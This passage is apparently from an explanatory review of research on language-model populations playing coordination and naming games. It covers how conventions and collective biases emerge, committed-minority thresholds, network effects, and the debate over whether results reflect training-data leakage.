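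None of this clearly improved results. Groups had similar success rates under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better ($p$ = 0.014). Riedl estimated that the third prompt's indirect benefit, from increasing synergy in the first ten rounds, was 3.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 7 and a $p$-value of 0.053. This is weak evidence for a small effect. Over whole games, synergy between pairs was significant in only 18% of groups with the third prompt, compared with 37% with the plain prompt and 44% with personas alone.

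Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt. With three of the models, groups given only personas succeeded more often than groups also instructed to think about others. For Qwen3, the success rates were 71% and 58%. Qwen3 agents often got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, reasoning in circles about whether the others had changed their guesses. One agent got unstuck by deciding that "we must assume others are constant", which made the task manageable but meant it no longer tried to predict what the others would do.

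## Conventions in populations of language models

Two language models that interact once can rely only on what they learned in training, such as a shared sense of which answer stands out. If copies of a model interact repeatedly and keep a record of past interactions, they could also develop a convention of their own. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which a population must agree on a name while its members interact only in pairs.

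### How the game works

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Each interaction has four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
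4. Each agent adds the two names and the result to its memory, which holds its last five interactions.

The prompt describes a two-player game and asks which name Player 1 should choose to maximise its own points. It does not mention a population or a change of partner, and agents earn nothing extra if the whole population agrees.

The researchers measured how often Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, makes each choice in its first three interactions when the only names are Q and M. The table uses these figures to follow one possible run with four agents. The percentages give the chance of each choice.

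| Interaction | One agent's choice | The other agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: Q (49%) | Agent 2: M (51%) | Mismatch |
| 2 | Agent 3: M (51%) | Agent 4: M (51%) | Match |
| 3 | Agent 1: M (95%) | Agent 3: M (99%) | Match |
| 4 | Agent 2: Q (99.5%) | Agent 4: M (99%) | Mismatch |
| 5 | Agent 1: M (100%) | Agent 2: M (85%) | Match |
| 6 | Agent 3: M (99.9%) | Agent 4: M (16%) | Match |

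In interactions 3 to 5, every agent chose the name its last partner had chosen. Copying alone cannot bring a population to agreement, because it doesn't change how many agents are inclined towards each name. Two agents that match keep the same name, and two that mismatch swap names. The population can agree only because agents sometimes don't copy, as in the last interaction, when agent 4 kept M although its previous partner had chosen Q.

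Because their weights are fixed, the agents learn only in context, through changes to their memories. The same memory always gives the same probabilities, so two copies of a model differ only in their memories. With two names to choose from, there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. In a follow-up by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded several models' probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate populations. The results closely matched those from running the models themselves. A population's convention therefore exists only in its agents' memories, and clearing them would return every agent to its opening preference.

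### Consensus and collective bias

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama, all now old. Each population had 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters, which the program shuffled for each agent at every interaction. Populations of all four models reached consensus, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 30 interactions per agent. Llama 3 also reached consensus in populations of up to 200 agents and with lists of up to 26 letters.

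When the list of names was the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations settled on A. Single agents with empty memories already overwhelmingly preferred A, which is enough to explain the outcome. The results with Q and M are more surprising. The last two columns show how many agents had to insist on the other name to overturn an established one.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
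|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the models had a reliable preference in its first choice, yet M became the convention in every run with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. The evidence is weak for Claude, whose runs split 26 to 14, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

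The bias toward M comes from the cases where agents don't copy their last partner. After two mismatches, a Llama 3.1 agent chooses M 55% of the time even if its last partner chose Q, but chooses Q only 15% of the time if its last partner chose M. Copying keeps the balance between the names steady, so even occasional departures that favour M can lead the whole population to adopt it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That holds for an agent's first choice, but researchers can find the bias in an isolated model by showing the model every possible memory. This is why the stored probabilities were enough to reproduce it. The agents bring a shared preference to the game in how they respond to experience.

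Flint and colleagues found that interaction can strengthen or reverse agents' initial preferences, or create a preference where there was none. For instance, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

### Committed minorities

To test how firmly a population holds to a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on that name. They then introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always choose the other name. These agents cause mismatches, but the rest of the population keeps its convention until their number passes a threshold, when everyone switches. In experiments with people, this threshold was about 25% of the group, whereas the models' thresholds ranged from none to 67%, a majority. The Llama 3 figures come from a larger population with a shorter memory, so they are not directly comparable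 with the others.

Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. Q is therefore not a stable convention for these agents, and their choice of M is hardly arbitrary. The choice comes closest to arbitrary with Claude, because either name could become the convention, and either one lasted until five committed agents opposed it.

The threshold also depends on the committed agents' position in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities to simulate 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. In the network where the number of neighbours varied most between agents, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most neighbours, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours.

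### Two objections and the reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the memory rule makes consensus trivial. They say the program cuts an agent's list down to the matched name after each match, which makes further matches on that name more likely. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They answer that what needs explaining is agreement across the population, not within a pair. If every pair kept the first name it matched on, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. They add that a rule that treats all names alike cannot explain collective bias.

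The objection does not explain the consensus. The original paper describes cutting down the list only for a simplified theoretical model, which it compares with the language models. The language models receive a record of recent interactions, and the published measurements include memories in which an earlier mismatch remains after a match. In the follow-up, the memory explicitly drops only its oldest entry, and almost all populations still converged.

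Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce a known result. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less accurate in predicting the global outcome. The last question is leading because it presupposes that the game converges.

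In response, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models whether they were facing one player or a population. The models always answered one player, so they were not applying knowledge of how populations behave. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents following a memorised script would ignore a committed minority, and that a script cannot explain why Llama 3.1 abandons Q or why the bias differs between models.

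The training-data objection could explain why the models reached consensus, because they may have learned in training that matching a partner's recent choices is a good strategy. It does not explain which name wins, since nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. The thresholds, between 0 and 67%, also do not look as if they were memorised from the human figure. However, the reversals are weaker evidence than the reply suggests. They rule out a memorised outcome but not a memorised strategy, because an agent that had learned from textbooks to match its recent partners would also switch once enough of them did.

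A test in the original paper's supplement complicates the idea that the model memorised its strategy. Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 47% or 69% of the time, depending on the name, before instruction tuning (the stage that trains a text predictor to follow requests), and about 99% of the time afterwards. Training on text about coordination games was apparently not enough to produce the strategy, although the untuned model may have learned it without applying it to this prompt.

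### Telling an agreement from a shared prior

A *shared prior* is a preference that every agent already has before the game begins. If a shared prior explains the consensus, agents should agree from the start and settle on the same name in every run. If the convention forms through interaction, agents should disagree at first, and the name they settle on should depend on their earlier interactions.

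*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. Ten of twelve small open models formed conventions in populations of 24, six of them after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. For the five whose records survived, agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. But every agent had received the list in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name.

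Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. The five models still settled on the same name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. Bin Tareaf concludes that a shared prior over the names drives the agreement and that some negotiation reappears without the common order. The fastest case involved little negotiation. A convention requires matches in at least 95% of the last 50 interactions, so a population that reached one at interaction 75 had at most two mismatches after the first 25.

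Agents are less likely to have an existing preference among unfamiliar symbols. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings, chosen so that single agents had no initial preference, and also reworded the prompt in two ways. Populations still reached a biased consensus. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had no list to choose from and invented words for five unfamiliar objects. They began with many different words and had no successful interaction until round 35, but they all agreed on a word for each object by the end of 200 rounds. A population with a strong shared prior would have agreed sooner.

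New symbols do not hide the game itself. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that any disguise would, and suggest inventing a game that no training text describes. Bin Tareaf tried new cover stories for the naming game and four other experiments, and separately asked the models whether they recognised each one. Recognition did not predict how they behaved. Another version of the naming game rewarded agents for choosing different names. This did not reverse the finding that conventions form, which Bin Tareaf counts as a sign of robustness. But if the agents kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, the result is closer to a sign that the finding is not robust, because a convention is supposed to persist by helping people coordinate.

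Whether separate runs end differently depends on the size of the population. Flint and colleagues found that agents settle on the favoured word more often as the population grows, until every run that reaches consensus settles on it. This happened with as few as two agents for one model and pair of words, and with about 10,000 for another. Chance has more influence in small populations, where early random outcomes can lead the agents to agree on the less favoured word. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a regularity as a norm only if similar populations can settle on different ones, so by their definition the same agents can have a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

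A more direct way to test the influence of interaction is to change which agents meet without changing how they respond. Passaro and colleagues compared populations where any two agents could meet with ones where each agent had only a few neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs in every kind of network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Both outcomes came from the same stored responses, so the agents' preferences alone cannot have determined the winner. In most cases, though, preferences evidently had more influence than the network did.

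Flint Ashery and colleagues found the clearest evidence that experience can override a preference when they filled the agents' memories with Q. Populations of every model except Llama 3.1 kept using Q, including Llama 3, which had never settled on it by itself. However, a single committed agent among 48 could make the population abandon it.

### Following partners or repeating what worked

With only two names, an agent that abandons a failed choice also copies its partner. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used ten letters as names, which separates the two behaviours. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight networks where each agent had three neighbours, and gave them memories of two, five or ten interactions. Across 2,000 tests with an empty memory, the model's first choices were spread almost evenly over the letters. The researchers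 then ran 432 games of 1,600 interactions each.

Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents. The other four, which the paper calls centralised, had longer paths and mostly consisted of tight clusters. A game has settled when the number of names in use stays close to its final level, even if more than one name remains.

| Network | Memory | Matches at the end | Interactions to settle |
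|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory made agents settle more slowly in decentralised networks and faster in centralised ones, but it left more names in use in both. In a centralised network, each cluster can quickly adopt a different name, and its members then match in most interactions even though the population as a whole disagrees.

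To find out what the agents were responding to, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two simple rules. *Fictitious play* is the counting method that Boutilier's agents used. If a share $b_i$ of remembered partners chose name $i$, that name is worth

$$U_i = 100\,b_i - 50\,(1-b_i)$$

The reinforcement rule instead values a name by the average points the agent earned when it chose that name, and gives untried names a value of zero. Suppose an agent has chosen D twice while its partners chose F both times. Fictitious play values F at 100 and every other name at −50. The reinforcement rule values D at −50 and F at zero, the same as eight other names the agent has never tried.

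Fictitious play gave the agents' choices a higher probability than the reinforcement rule did at every memory length, and its advantage was largest with a memory of two. The agents were therefore using their partners' choices, not just repeating names that had been rewarded. The rules looked more alike on the paper's accuracy measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the agent's choice is among the rule's top-ranked names. That measure favors the reinforcement rule, which in the example would be counted as correct whichever of nine names the agent chose.

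Agents must have used more than their latest interaction, since otherwise a memory of ten would have had the same effect as a memory of two. A longer memory preserves names that neighbours have since dropped, which may be why it slowed agreement in decentralised networks. When the researchers showed 240 of the recorded histories to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, these models made the same choice as Gemini in 94% and 95% of cases. Models from three companies thus respond to past interactions in much the same way, as one would expect if they had all learned a similar strategy in training.

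The agents followed their recent partners, but they could not track the whole group or anticipate a particular partner, because the prompt never identified the partner or described the rest of the population. An agent with one neighbour that uses D and another that uses F could not tell which it was facing. In all eight networks, agents that linked different parts of the network matched less often than the others. If the record included each partner's identity, an agent that anticipates would choose D with the neighbour that uses D and F with the other, while an agent that follows the most common name in its memory would treat both the same.
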